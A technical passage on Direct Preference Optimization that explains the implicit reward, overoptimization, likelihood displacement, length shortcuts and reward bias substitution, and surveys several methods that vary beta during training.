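As beta falls, the model gives C more often, but C's implicit reward goes down because the constant, beta × log Z, grows from 0.86 to 1.31. Therefore, only the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers to the same prompt, under the same model, has a clear meaning.

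In RLHF, a bad result can come from a bad reward model or from reinforcement learning that failed to optimize a good one, and a developer can test the reward model on fresh labels to find out which. DPO has no such division. Let t be the model that would be optimal for the gold reward at the same beta. Then, apart from the constant for the prompt, the implicit reward of an answer minus its gold reward equals

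beta × log [p(y|x) / t(y|x)].

The error in the implicit reward is beta times the error in the model's log-probability for an answer. Rafailov and colleagues connected these two errors in 2024 for answers outside the preference data.

A small beta also makes the model's errors hard to see in the implicit reward. Suppose raters are evenly split between two answers, but the model gives the first 1,000 times too often and the second at the right rate. At beta = 1, the reward gap between them is wrong by 6.9, so the implicit reward would predict that nearly all raters prefer the first answer. At beta = 0.1, the gap is wrong by only 0.69, and the predicted share is 67%.

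### Training metrics and answer quality

The difference in implicit reward between two answers can be used to measure accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher log-ratio of policy to reference probability. This requires no sampling. The constant for the prompt cancels, and multiplying by beta doesn't change which answer scores higher.

Rafailov and colleagues compared this accuracy with the GPT-4 win rates from their Pythia sweep. They found almost no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fit the labels better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. Training loss was no better correlated with win rate, although in pretraining and instruction tuning a lower loss usually goes with a better model.

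A hump-shaped win-rate curve would produce this result even without noise. If accuracy rises steadily while the win rate climbs from 40% to 55% and then drops back to 40%, the two have a correlation near zero. Noise of about 3 points in each win rate would also hide a weak relationship. Accuracy may well be informative early in training, but a developer who sees it improve can't tell which side of the peak the model is on. In the three-answer example by Gopalan and colleagues, which is an extreme case, DPO reaches the exact minimum of its loss with a model worse than the reference.

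*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* uses a stricter statistic, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability, without dividing by the reference model's probability. Most of the publicly available preference-tuned models in the study scored below 60% on common datasets, where random guessing would score 50%. Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability and therefore the model's score. Zephyr-7B-DPO, for instance, ranked 42% of pairs correctly on raw probabilities and 54% after an adjustment for length.

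The paper also calculates the ranking accuracy that perfect training would achieve, which a large beta limits. When 80% of raters agree, the optimal margin at beta = 1 is only log 4, so perfect training cannot correct a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly by more than 4 to 1. For Zephyr, this ideal accuracy was still 98% or 99% at the median of the beta values tried, so most of the shortfall in ranking accuracy came from imperfect training.

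In runs on Anthropic's dialogues, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the reference model's wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its minimum. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c nats, the ranking becomes correct only once the loss on that pair falls below log(1 + e^(−beta × c)). For beta = 0.1 and a gap of 30 nats, which is 0.1 nats per token over 300 tokens, the loss must fall below about 0.05. It starts at 0.69, so it can fall a long way while the ranking stays wrong.

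The same paper tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during the training of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with GPT-4 judging 500 answers. Both rose at first. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling, so stopping training at the lowest test loss would have been too late. A second experiment used a modified loss to vary the reference model's influence, and accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when that influence was strong. The paper speculates that increasing the margins too much damages the writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

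### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Overoptimization involves answers unlike those in the training data, so it matters how well the implicit reward scores such answers. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared it with an explicit reward model, a language model with one added layer that outputs a score. They trained both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference datasets at a time, and tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

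On the dataset used for training, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of experiments, which amounts to a tie. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90% of experiments, with an average gap of 3% and a maximum of 7%. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit model was also less accurate when only the prompts changed and when only the source of the answers changed.

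A gap of a few percent had a visible effect on the final model. The experiments used the explicit and implicit rewards to label new answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for two further rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. All the reported DPO runs used a beta of 0.03, a weak penalty on drift from the reference model, so they don't show whether an implicit reward that had drifted less would have generalized better.

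Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's sensitivity to wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from an internal representation of the whole text, and that representation mostly reflects meaning, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-ratios for individual tokens. They analyzed a single training step and found that raising the implicit reward of one answer can lower that of another with the same meaning if the two share few tokens.

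To test this, they trained both kinds of model to prefer four answers that expressed agreement with a statement over four that expressed disagreement. Both reached 100% accuracy on those answers. On paraphrases, the explicit model stayed at 100% and the implicit one fell to about 2%, so it nearly always preferred the wrong answer. This test was deliberately extreme, with only eight answers. In a more realistic test, with six language models trained on a general chat dataset, explicit models were usually better on paraphrased and translated answers. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit models did as well or better. The implicit reward is therefore fragile when the same content appears in new words, but it is not worse on everything unfamiliar.

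Some researchers had suspected another cause, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with the task of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. As an implicit reward model, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model picked the correct route from a pair on new graphs with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route itself.

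A model can provably reach near-perfect accuracy on labelled pairs and still fail at the task whenever it has to write the answer. The implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by d without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of e^(d/beta). With d = 1, this factor is 2.7 at beta = 1 and about 22,000 at beta = 0.1. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model may still produce one very rarely at either beta.

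### Why preferred answers become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the rejected answers falls, as it should, but so does the probability of the preferred ones, which often alarms people running DPO for the first time. The loss allows this because it depends only on the margin between the two.

In their 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues repeat an explanation from earlier work. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so these answers look roughly like samples from q. The average log-ratio on them is then approximately

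average over q of log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)] = −KL(q, p).

The forward KL divergence averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the KL in the penalty averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL can't be negative, so the average log-ratio, which is its negative, starts at zero and falls below zero as the model moves away from the reference. The average implicit reward on preferred answers is beta times this log-ratio.

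A falling likelihood is therefore a sign of drift, but training is meant to cause some drift. A model that learns to write better answers than those in the dataset has to take probability from other answers, possibly including the dataset's own. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the square root of this forward KL, measured on held-out preferred answers, and got nearly the same hump as with the ordinary KL. They concluded that improvement requires some decline in likelihood, but that too much does harm.

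The approximation depends on the reference model having learned the preferred answers well. If that model was trained on other data, the average log-ratio can rise at first. The approximation also doesn't show where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) investigates this question.

Razin et al. use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the preferred answer's probability during DPO training. It is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In their simplest experiments, they trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt that asks the model to agree or disagree in one token. The preferred token's probability fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability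 of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. IPO produced similar results.

The cause is how a language model computes probabilities. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its unembedding. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The DPO gradient pushes h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

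Suppose the unembeddings had only two entries, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis. The agreement entries for "No" and "Never" then largely cancel, and the push is (0.2, −0.8).

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score after one unit of the push |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | −0.36 |
| Never | (−1.2, 1) | −1.04 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | +0.20 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 0.68, as the loss is designed to make it do, but the token that gains probability is "Yes". The danger is greatest when the two answers are similar, because subtracting one from the other removes most of what they have in common.

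For longer answers, Razin and colleagues (2024) derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two answers, and found that pairs with high scores caused most of the displacement. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference learning to refuse unsafe requests, displacement lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

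The two views conflict less than they seem to, because their evidence comes from different kinds of tasks. The evidence that some decline helps comes from summarization, where many different answers are about as good as the preferred one, while the evidence of harm comes from tasks where an opposite answer is readily available, such as agreeing or complying. The average implicit reward on preferred answers can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires reading what the model now writes.

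### Warning signs in the next-token probabilities

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for signals that would show when the decline had gone too far. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on a public set of 62,600 preference pairs and a private set of more than 100,000. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss like SLiC's, and tried six values of each method's main hyperparameter, which for DPO is beta. Every 50 steps, they measured quality with a closed-source reward model that compared the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

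A higher likelihood of the preferred answers did not reliably predict better quality, and neither did a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers. The best models usually fell in the middle of the range on both measures. A quadratic curve fit the relationship between likelihood and quality with about a quarter less error than a straight line, but this is only mild evidence of a peak, because the quadratic has an extra free parameter and so always fits at least as well.

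The best amount of decline in the likelihood of the preferred answers also depended on the test. Models that kept this likelihood higher did better on two sets of factual questions, while models with a somewhat lower likelihood wrote more varied text and won more open-ended comparisons. A beta chosen on chat comparisons may therefore be too small for a model used mostly to answer factual questions.

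Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs, both based on the ten most probable next tokens.

- With DPO and IPO, the entropy of these ten tokens, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread among them, first rises and then falls. The tokens of the preferred answers start near the top, so lowering them evens out the list. Once they drop below their rivals, the rivals begin to dominate and the entropy falls again. This reversal often coincided with the peak in quality.
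- With the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the ten tokens shrank. The model then sampled more often from the long tail of unlikely tokens, which can make it mix languages in the middle of an answer.

Both signs can be checked without a judge or labels, and Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when they appear. They also tried to prevent the decline by adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred answers, at several weights and three values of beta. The term affected quality only when it changed the likelihood, and it could push the likelihood too high, which also lowered quality.

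The evidence comes from one company's models and one judge, and "often coincided" allows for exceptions. Some tasks, such as picking a random number, also call for an even spread of probability across possible answers. The signs are a reason to inspect a checkpoint, but relying on them instead of inspecting it would be risky.

### Length as a shortcut

Raters tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can lower its DPO loss by learning to write longer ones. Park and colleagues, whose work Rafailov and colleagues build on, found that DPO models' answers kept getting longer during training after their quality had stopped improving.

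In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward could be explained by answer length. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each checkpoint of their Pythia models and fitted the log-ratio of each answer as a constant times its length. The fit was much closer for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and closer at smaller KL budgets, which probably means in runs that stayed near the reference model. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature of the preference data first and relies on it even where it no longer applies.

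The relationship between an answer's length and its log-ratio is partly arithmetic. The log-ratio is a sum over the answer's tokens, and on a model's own answers the expected contribution of each token is zero or positive. Longer answers therefore tend to have larger log-ratios even in a model with no preference for length. The differences between model sizes are more informative than the closeness of any single fit, though they may also reflect how far each model had drifted from its reference model.

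Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with Park and colleagues' correction, which adds a length term to the DPO loss. Lamparth and colleagues explain that, with perfect optimization, this produces the model DPO would have reached if the reward were reduced by a fixed amount for each token of an answer. The corrected model won more comparisons once the evaluation adjusted for length. But its win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length is only one of several shortcuts. In part of the KL range, the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one, and Rafailov and colleagues suspect that the correction might even make overoptimization worse.

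### What happens after one bias is corrected

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues offered an explanation for results like this. Flaws in a learned reward tend to occur together, so penalizing one can push the model towards another, a failure they call reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward, at three strengths with four random seeds each. The table compares runs without a penalty to runs with the strongest one.

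| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. One likely reason is that the penalty discourages cautious phrases because they take up tokens, and reward models already tend to favour confident answers.

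Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule such failures out. Their proof uses a single reward, a single set of test answers and four reference models. In this example, removing the reward for length changes the average quality of the trained model's answers by

−(correlation between length and quality in the reference model) / beta.

If the correlation is −0.5, quality improves by 0.5/beta, and if it is +0.5, quality falls by the same amount. The scores on the test answers are identical in both cases, even if the test includes the gold reward of every answer. A smaller beta makes either change larger.

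The remedy is to compare answers written by the models from before and after the correction, measuring their true quality and every other feature that might have shifted, such as confidence, length and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections surveyed reported all of this. Even this method can only detect shifts in features that somebody thought to measure.

An appendix extends the argument to DPO. The before-and-after comparison works unchanged for DPO models because it never uses the implicit reward. The proof that fixed tests fail also applies to corrections made directly to a finished model's implicit reward. But Lamparth and colleagues did not train a DPO model, and Rafailov and colleagues did not measure confidence in their length experiment, so nobody has yet shown that this substitution caused the hump that remained in that experiment.

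### Measuring drift and quality from outside

A developer who trains with DPO still has three practical ways to look for overoptimization, and all of them need data that the training run doesn't produce.

The statistic that takes the least compute is the KL divergence on answers sampled from the current model, which the sweeps used to measure drift. Unlike the average over preferred answers, it includes answers that are not in the dataset, and it shows how far the model has moved at the chosen beta. But it doesn't distinguish improvements from regressions. The KL at which quality peaks also varies with the model, the data and the method, so a value from someone else's sweep is only a rough guide. And because the KL divergence is an average, it can hide a large shift on a few prompts, such as the unsafe requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped refusing.

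An outside judge, either a language model or a separately trained reward model, can score the same sampled answers and so supply the missing second curve. As in RLHF, a separate reward model grows less reliable as the language model drifts. Both kinds of judge can favour length or a confident tone, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* cites several studies in which language-model judges failed to detect that an answer did not follow its instructions. A judge trained on the same preference data as the model is likely to make the same mistakes. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by a judge's score is also a mild form of optimization against that judge, so a different judge needs to check the final choice.

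Human labels come closest to measuring real quality, provided they compare fresh answers from the current model with a baseline. Held-out labels on existing pairs are easy to set aside, but they only measure the implicit reward's accuracy, which hardly tracks quality. Every new checkpoint needs its own labels, and the choice of raters can bias them. The main obstacle is cost. Distinguishing a 53% win rate from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,100 comparisons. For a single method and model size, the Pythia sweep had seven values of beta and five checkpoints for each. Evaluating them all would take about 39,000 human comparisons, more than two-fifths of the number in the dataset that trained the models.

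## Experiments that change beta during training or by example

Even a carefully evaluated sweep of beta gives one value for the whole dataset and training run, but preference pairs differ. Some contain a correct answer and an obvious mistake, others contain two decent answers with no clear winner, and some are mislabeled. Since 2024, several groups have therefore varied beta by batch, by pair, by prompt or over time. All of them report better models than DPO with a fixed beta.

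Varying beta can raise a benchmark score by moving the model to a better point on the curve that fixed betas trace, or by reaching a point above that curve. In the three-answer example from the theory of beta, changing a fixed beta only moved the model along one curve, on which the gold reward never passed about 0.57. If a rule instead gives a larger beta to comparisons involving the padded answer C, so that training treats C as if its proxy reward were 1 instead of 2, the model reaches a gold reward of 0.70 at beta = 0.5, with a KL of 0.33 nats. A fixed beta of 1 gave only 0.56 at almost the same KL.

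At DPO's optimum, beta times the margin equals the reward gap, so doubling beta for one pair has the same effect as halving that pair's gap. A per-pair beta in effect changes the proxy reward, and it improves the curve only if it shrinks the gaps that the proxy got wrong. A beta shared by all pairs leaves the proxy reward unchanged, even if beta varies over time, and only moves the target along the same curve. Real runs stop before reaching the target, though, so the path they take can affect the result. A win rate at a single setting isn't enough to distinguish a better curve from a different point on the old one.

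### Beta-DPO: one beta per batch

In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the best beta depends on the data. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogues, where the two answers are often similar, and on a copy whose rejected answers were written by a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. On the original pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the altered pairs, a larger beta helped. The best beta can therefore differ between datasets, but this experiment doesn't show that it varies within a single dataset.

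Their rule measures each pair by its implicit reward gap M, which is the margin times a base value beta0. In the per-pair version,

beta = beta0 × [1 + g × (M − M0)],

where M0 is a running average of M and g is a gain, usually best between 0.6 and 1. The reasoning is that a wide gap marks an uninformative pair, on which the model should move cautiously, and a narrow gap marks an informative one.

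With beta0 = 0.1, M0 = 1 and g = 0.6, a pair with a margin m of 20 nats has M = 2, which raises beta to 0.16. The pair's gradient weight, beta / (1 + e^(beta × m)), falls by about half, from 0.012 to 0.006. The table shows the same calculation for other margins.

| Margin (nats) | Beta under the rule | Weight at a fixed beta of 0.1 | Weight under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
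| 10 | 0.10 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| −10 | −0.02 | 0.073 | −0.009 |

The caution at wide margins works as intended. At narrow margins the smaller beta would eventually allow a larger margin, but it weakens the immediate gradient, which almost vanishes for a pair that the model has moved the wrong way. At a margin of −10 nats, beta turns negative and the loss trains the model to prefer the rejected answer. Rho raised the same objection to negative beta in the batch version.

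Wu and colleagues found the per-pair rule unstable and averaged M over each batch instead. If the five pairs in the table made up a batch, they would all get a beta of 0.058. In a real batch of 64, beta would probably change much less. If M has a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the batch average has a standard deviation of about 0.125, which moves beta by 7% or 8%. Since M0 follows the average, beta keeps returning to beta0.

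A second component filters the data. It randomly samples 80% of the pairs in each batch, favoring those whose M is close to M0, because extreme values suggest that a pair is either trivial or mislabeled.

GPT-4 compared the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers with the preferred answers in the dialogues. The model won 51.5% of comparisons with DPO, 55.2% with the varying beta alone, 53.4% with the filter alone and 57.1% with both. When the altered pairs made up 40% of the data, the win rate fell to 29.2% with DPO, 34.9% with the batch rule and 16.8% with the per-pair rule.

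Wu and colleagues report win rates but not KL, so we can't tell from their results whether their method improved the curve of win rate against KL. They also tried nine values of the gain and five filtering ratios, while the DPO baseline in their main comparison used a beta of 0.1, even though their first experiment had shown that the best fixed beta depends on the data.

### Epsilon-DPO: a test on each pair

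Epsilon-DPO, the method in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, checks for each preference pair whether a slightly smaller or slightly larger beta would separate the two answers better. Training a model at each beta would take far too much compute, so the method estimates what those models would output. In the exact solution, dividing beta by 1 + ε multiplies every log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model by 1 + ε, up to normalization. Epsilon-DPO applies this to the next-token scores, extrapolating from the reference model through the current model for the smaller beta and interpolating between them for the larger one. DPO already computes both models' scores, so the check needs no extra pass through either network.

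Each pair trains with the smaller beta, beta / (1 + ε), if that value widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, or with the larger beta, beta / (1 − ε), if that one does. The average beta over the batch becomes the starting beta for the next step. The ε chosen for the experiments was 0.01, so each change is about 1%.

When applied to whole answers, the estimate scales the log-ratios by 1 + ε. With ε = 0.01, a margin of 20 nats becomes 20.2 and one of −20 becomes −20.2, so the smaller beta is chosen whenever the margin is positive. With token-by-token normalization, the margin must instead exceed, to first order, the next-token KL accumulated along the preferred answer minus that accumulated along the rejected one. Broadly, epsilon-DPO still lowers beta on pairs that the model already separates and raises it on the others.

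This is the opposite of beta-DPO's rule, and measurements on DPO models confirmed it, since the pairs for which epsilon-DPO raised beta had smaller margins on average. Two examples suggest that the implicit reward gap is a poor guide to a pair's quality. In one, a user asked about the singer Bessie Smith, and the gap was very large (88) even though the preferred answer was little more than two links and the rejected one told her life story. In the other, the gap was −43 even though the rejected answer recommended a baguette guide that it never supplied. Beta-DPO would treat the first pair as easy and the second as hard.

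Since all pairs start each step from a shared beta, the rule also changes beta over the course of training. If 70% of the pairs lowered beta and 30% raised it at every step, beta would halve in about 170 steps. Some of the benefit may therefore come from weakening the penalty during training.

The KL experiment trained Gemma-2-2B on Anthropic's dialogues with four starting values of beta, from 0.5 to 0.01. Every method used the same learning rate and made one pass through the data. PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, compared the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers. Epsilon-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. This comparison is fairer than one based on a single benchmark score because DPO got the same four betas. But four points per method make a coarse curve, and a higher peak doesn't by itself establish a lead at every level of KL.

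The main results come from a different setup, an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct model. On AlpacaEval 2, with win rates adjusted for answer length, DPO scored 40.3% and epsilon-DPO scored 46.4%. The DPO score came from the paper that introduced SimPO, which found that a beta of 0.01 worked best for DPO. Epsilon-DPO started from that beta and was tuned over four learning rates and three values of ε. In these runs, a larger ε made both KL and the score rise faster. The DPO baseline may have stopped before its peak, in which case some of the six-point gain comes from moving further along the same curve of score against KL.

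### TR-DPO: a reference model that moves

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, kept beta fixed and updated the reference model instead. Their trust-region method, TR-DPO, does this with either a soft update, which blends the current model's parameters into the reference after every step, or a hard update, which copies the current model into the reference at a fixed interval of steps.

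They argue that as margins grow, the DPO loss flattens and its curvature shrinks. Training often begins by lowering the probability of both answers in a pair, which shifts probability to answers outside the data, and a flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Moving the reference to the current model resets the margins to zero and restores the curvature.

In the exact theory, however, moving the reference is the same as lowering beta. Suppose training reaches its optimum, q × e^(r/beta) / Z. If that model becomes the new reference and training reaches the optimum again on the same data, the result is proportional to q × e^(2r/beta). A single run with half the beta would reach the same optimum, and ten rounds are equivalent to one run with a tenth of the beta. If TR-DPO improves the curve, the improvement must come from how real training falls short of the optimum.

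With a soft update and a blending weight of 0.6, the reference trails the model by less than one training step. The margin in the loss then stays near zero, so every pair keeps a weight of about beta/2, and Adam largely cancels that common factor. By this reasoning, beta hardly matters, and only the learning rate and the length of the run limit the drift. The soft update also makes the pair weights nearly equal, which weakens the protection they give against degeneration.

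Gorbatovski and colleagues measured KL from the original supervised model throughout. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues at several betas and had GPT-4 score its answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 on coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, the fixed and moving references scored alike. As KL rose, quality fell first with the fixed reference, while TR-DPO, which moves the reference, reached a higher peak at a higher KL. The same held for IPO. This is direct evidence that a moving reference gives better quality at the same KL, though only at large drift, and quality still falls after the later peak.

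TR-DPO did less well in the Gemma-2-2B experiment, where both versions drifted further than DPO and could not match epsilon-DPO at the same KL. That experiment used a different judge, and only one blending weight and one copying interval, neither tuned for the model. Whether a moving reference improves the curve seems to depend on the setup.

Win rates were also uneven. TR-DPO won more often than it lost in eight of twelve direct comparisons with DPO, which covered three Pythia sizes, two datasets and both updates, but six of those eight leads were under six points. The gains were much larger on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, where TR-DPO scored more than 27% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.2%, but the DPO figure again came from the SimPO paper rather than a new run.

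Updating the reference model during training has drawbacks besides the extra copying. Beta no longer limits, even in theory, how far the model ends up from where it started. The implicit reward becomes even harder to interpret because it now compares the model with a recent copy of itself. To measure the total drift, a developer must keep the original model for comparison.

### DualLoop-DPO: feedback from entropy and KL

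Chai built the only one of these methods that has an explicit KL target. DualLoop-DPO multiplies a base beta by 1 + 4H, where H is the entropy of the batch, a measure of the model's uncertainty. A slower loop adjusts the base at each step by the factor

e^(0.01 × (KL − target) / target),

using a smoothed KL and a target of 0.04. When KL is twice the target, the base grows by 1% per step. When KL is near zero, as at the start, it shrinks by 1%.

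With only 120 steps, the slow loop has little time to take effect. The base would need about 70 steps to fall from its initial 0.1 to its lower limit of 0.05 at 1% per step. The entropy term takes effect immediately, and an H of 0.5 triples beta. In such a short run, a larger beta mainly produces larger gradients, which may be why DualLoop-DPO did better.

This explanation is possible because Chai tried fixed betas of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and chose the largest, so the best fixed value may be higher. On 200 prompts, two language-model judges together preferred DualLoop-DPO to the fixed-beta model 86% of the time and to the untrained model 87% of the time. These figures are odd because the fixed-beta model had beaten the untrained one in at least 84% of an earlier set of 50 comparisons, so DualLoop-DPO should have won less often against it than against the untrained model.

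Removing the entropy loop lowered the win rate from 86% to 80%, and removing the smoothing of KL lowered it to 78%. On Anthropic's dialogues, where the judges looked for safety, the untrained model beat every DPO variant, and DualLoop-DPO won only 30.5% of its comparisons against it. Chai used a single random seed and did not plot quality against KL. The experiment is too small to test the attractive idea of steering towards a KL target.

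### Margin-adaptive DPO: a reward model returns

The methods so far judge pairs by the model's own behaviour, which the previous section found to be a weak guide. Rho first trains a separate reward model on the preference data and then uses its reward gap h to weight each pair in the DPO loss. For most pairs, the weight is

σ(c × h) / σ(h),

where c is above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for clear ones. Rho's aim is for the model to learn a gap of c × h instead of h. For close pairs, this amounts to dividing beta by c.

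For example, with c = 4 and a close pair whose reward gap is 1, the weight is 1.34 if the label agrees with the reward model. If the label disagrees, h is −1 and the weight is 0.07. The amplification therefore consists largely of discarding close labels that disagree with the reward model.

Clear pairs are damped much less than Rho's description suggests. When the gap exceeds the threshold, a label that contradicts the reward model keeps its full weight of 1, to stop the weights from exploding. The loss is then minimized at a target of at least h − 0.69 for any c. With h = 10 and c = 0.5, the target is 9.99 rather than 5.

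The ablation is consistent with this arithmetic. Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 98,000 Reddit summary comparisons, and Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 held-out posts, seeing each pair in both orders. The score is the win rate minus the loss rate against the untrained model. Across sampling temperatures, DPO scored 42 to 45 points, damping alone scored 48 to 52, and amplification alone scored 80 to 83. In a direct comparison, the full method beat DPO by 31 to 35 points.

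Rho tuned the baseline's beta more carefully than most of these comparisons did, trying 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. But it also tuned the new method's own parameters. With beta at 0.1, raising the maximum c from 2 to 6 lifted the new method's score from 39 to 59 points, and at the weakest setting it did no better than tuned DPO. Rho didn't measure KL, and a larger c acts like a smaller beta on close pairs, so the gain could include extra drift. However, discarding doubtful labels can also improve the curve.

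The method requires the second network and second training run that DPO was designed to avoid, but it also restores a fixed score that developers can plot against KL. Rho tested one model family on one task and does not claim that the method is better in general.

### Uncertainty-normalized margins: a beta for each prompt

Raters disagree more about some prompts than others. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt a scale q and an effective beta of beta0 / q. With beta0 = 0.05 and q between 0.5 and 2, beta ranges from 0.025 to 0.1. A constraint keeps beta's geometric mean over the training prompts at 0.05, so the rule can redistribute the penalty among prompts without changing its average level.

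The method also uses how strongly raters preferred an answer, a number k from 1 to 3 in the HelpSteer data. In the main version, the quantity inside the logistic loss is

(beta0 × m − k) / q.

With this term, the loss reaches its midpoint at a margin of 20 nats for a weak preference and 60 for a strong one, compared with zero in ordinary DPO. The term pushes the model toward more separation, and presumably more drift, at the same beta.

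Most prompts have only one comparison, which isn't enough to distinguish a noisy prompt from a small reward gap. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train five pilot models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, score the left-out pairs, and fit one small network that predicts q from features of the prompt. They don't claim that q recovers the raters' true noise. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the pilots took 1,133 training updates and the final model took 150, for a total of about eight and a half times as many updates as a plain DPO run. Variants of the method can reuse the pilots.

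The table gives win rates against DPO on 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, as judged by Skywork, a separate reward model. Each win rate has a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margins, same beta for every prompt | 50.6 | 54.8 |
| Strength margins with a beta per prompt | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| The same, with log-ratios divided by answer length | 61.5 | 65.3 |

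For the larger model, setting beta per prompt added almost nothing until Khorasani and colleagues also divided each log-ratio by the length of its answer. With that division, the learned scale helped, and the full method won 57.7% of comparisons against a version with q fixed at 1. This control isolates the effect of varying beta better than the controls in most of the other papers.

The DPO baseline received less tuning. The new method's search covered three margin strengths and three learning rates, while DPO kept a beta of 0.05. Khorasani and colleagues used one seed, reported no KL curve, and noted that their length-normalized coefficient doesn't imply an equal KL penalty. The judge's preference could therefore reflect a better tradeoff between quality and KL or a different amount of drift from the reference model.

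### Beta-DPO in other experiments

Beta-DPO is a baseline in several of the later papers, with very different results. In Rho's experiment it was the closest baseline, 2 to 11 points behind the new method. In Chai's, DualLoop-DPO beat it 91% of the time according to GPT-4o-mini but 64% according to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the results for epsilon-DPO were nearly the same. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, beta-DPO won 24.5% of its comparisons with ordinary DPO at 1 billion parameters and 8.7% at 8 billion, where its answers were more than twice as long.

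The last result probably reflects the implementation more than the idea. Wu and colleagues define the gap M as beta0 times the margin, but Khorasani and colleagues applied the rule to the margin itself. With beta0 = 0.05 and a gain of 0.2, a batch whose average margin is 5 nats below the running average should lower beta to 0.0475. Without the factor of beta0, the formula gives zero, and beta drops to their minimum of 0.001. A model trained repeatedly with such a weak penalty may drift far from the reference model, and very long answers are a common symptom.

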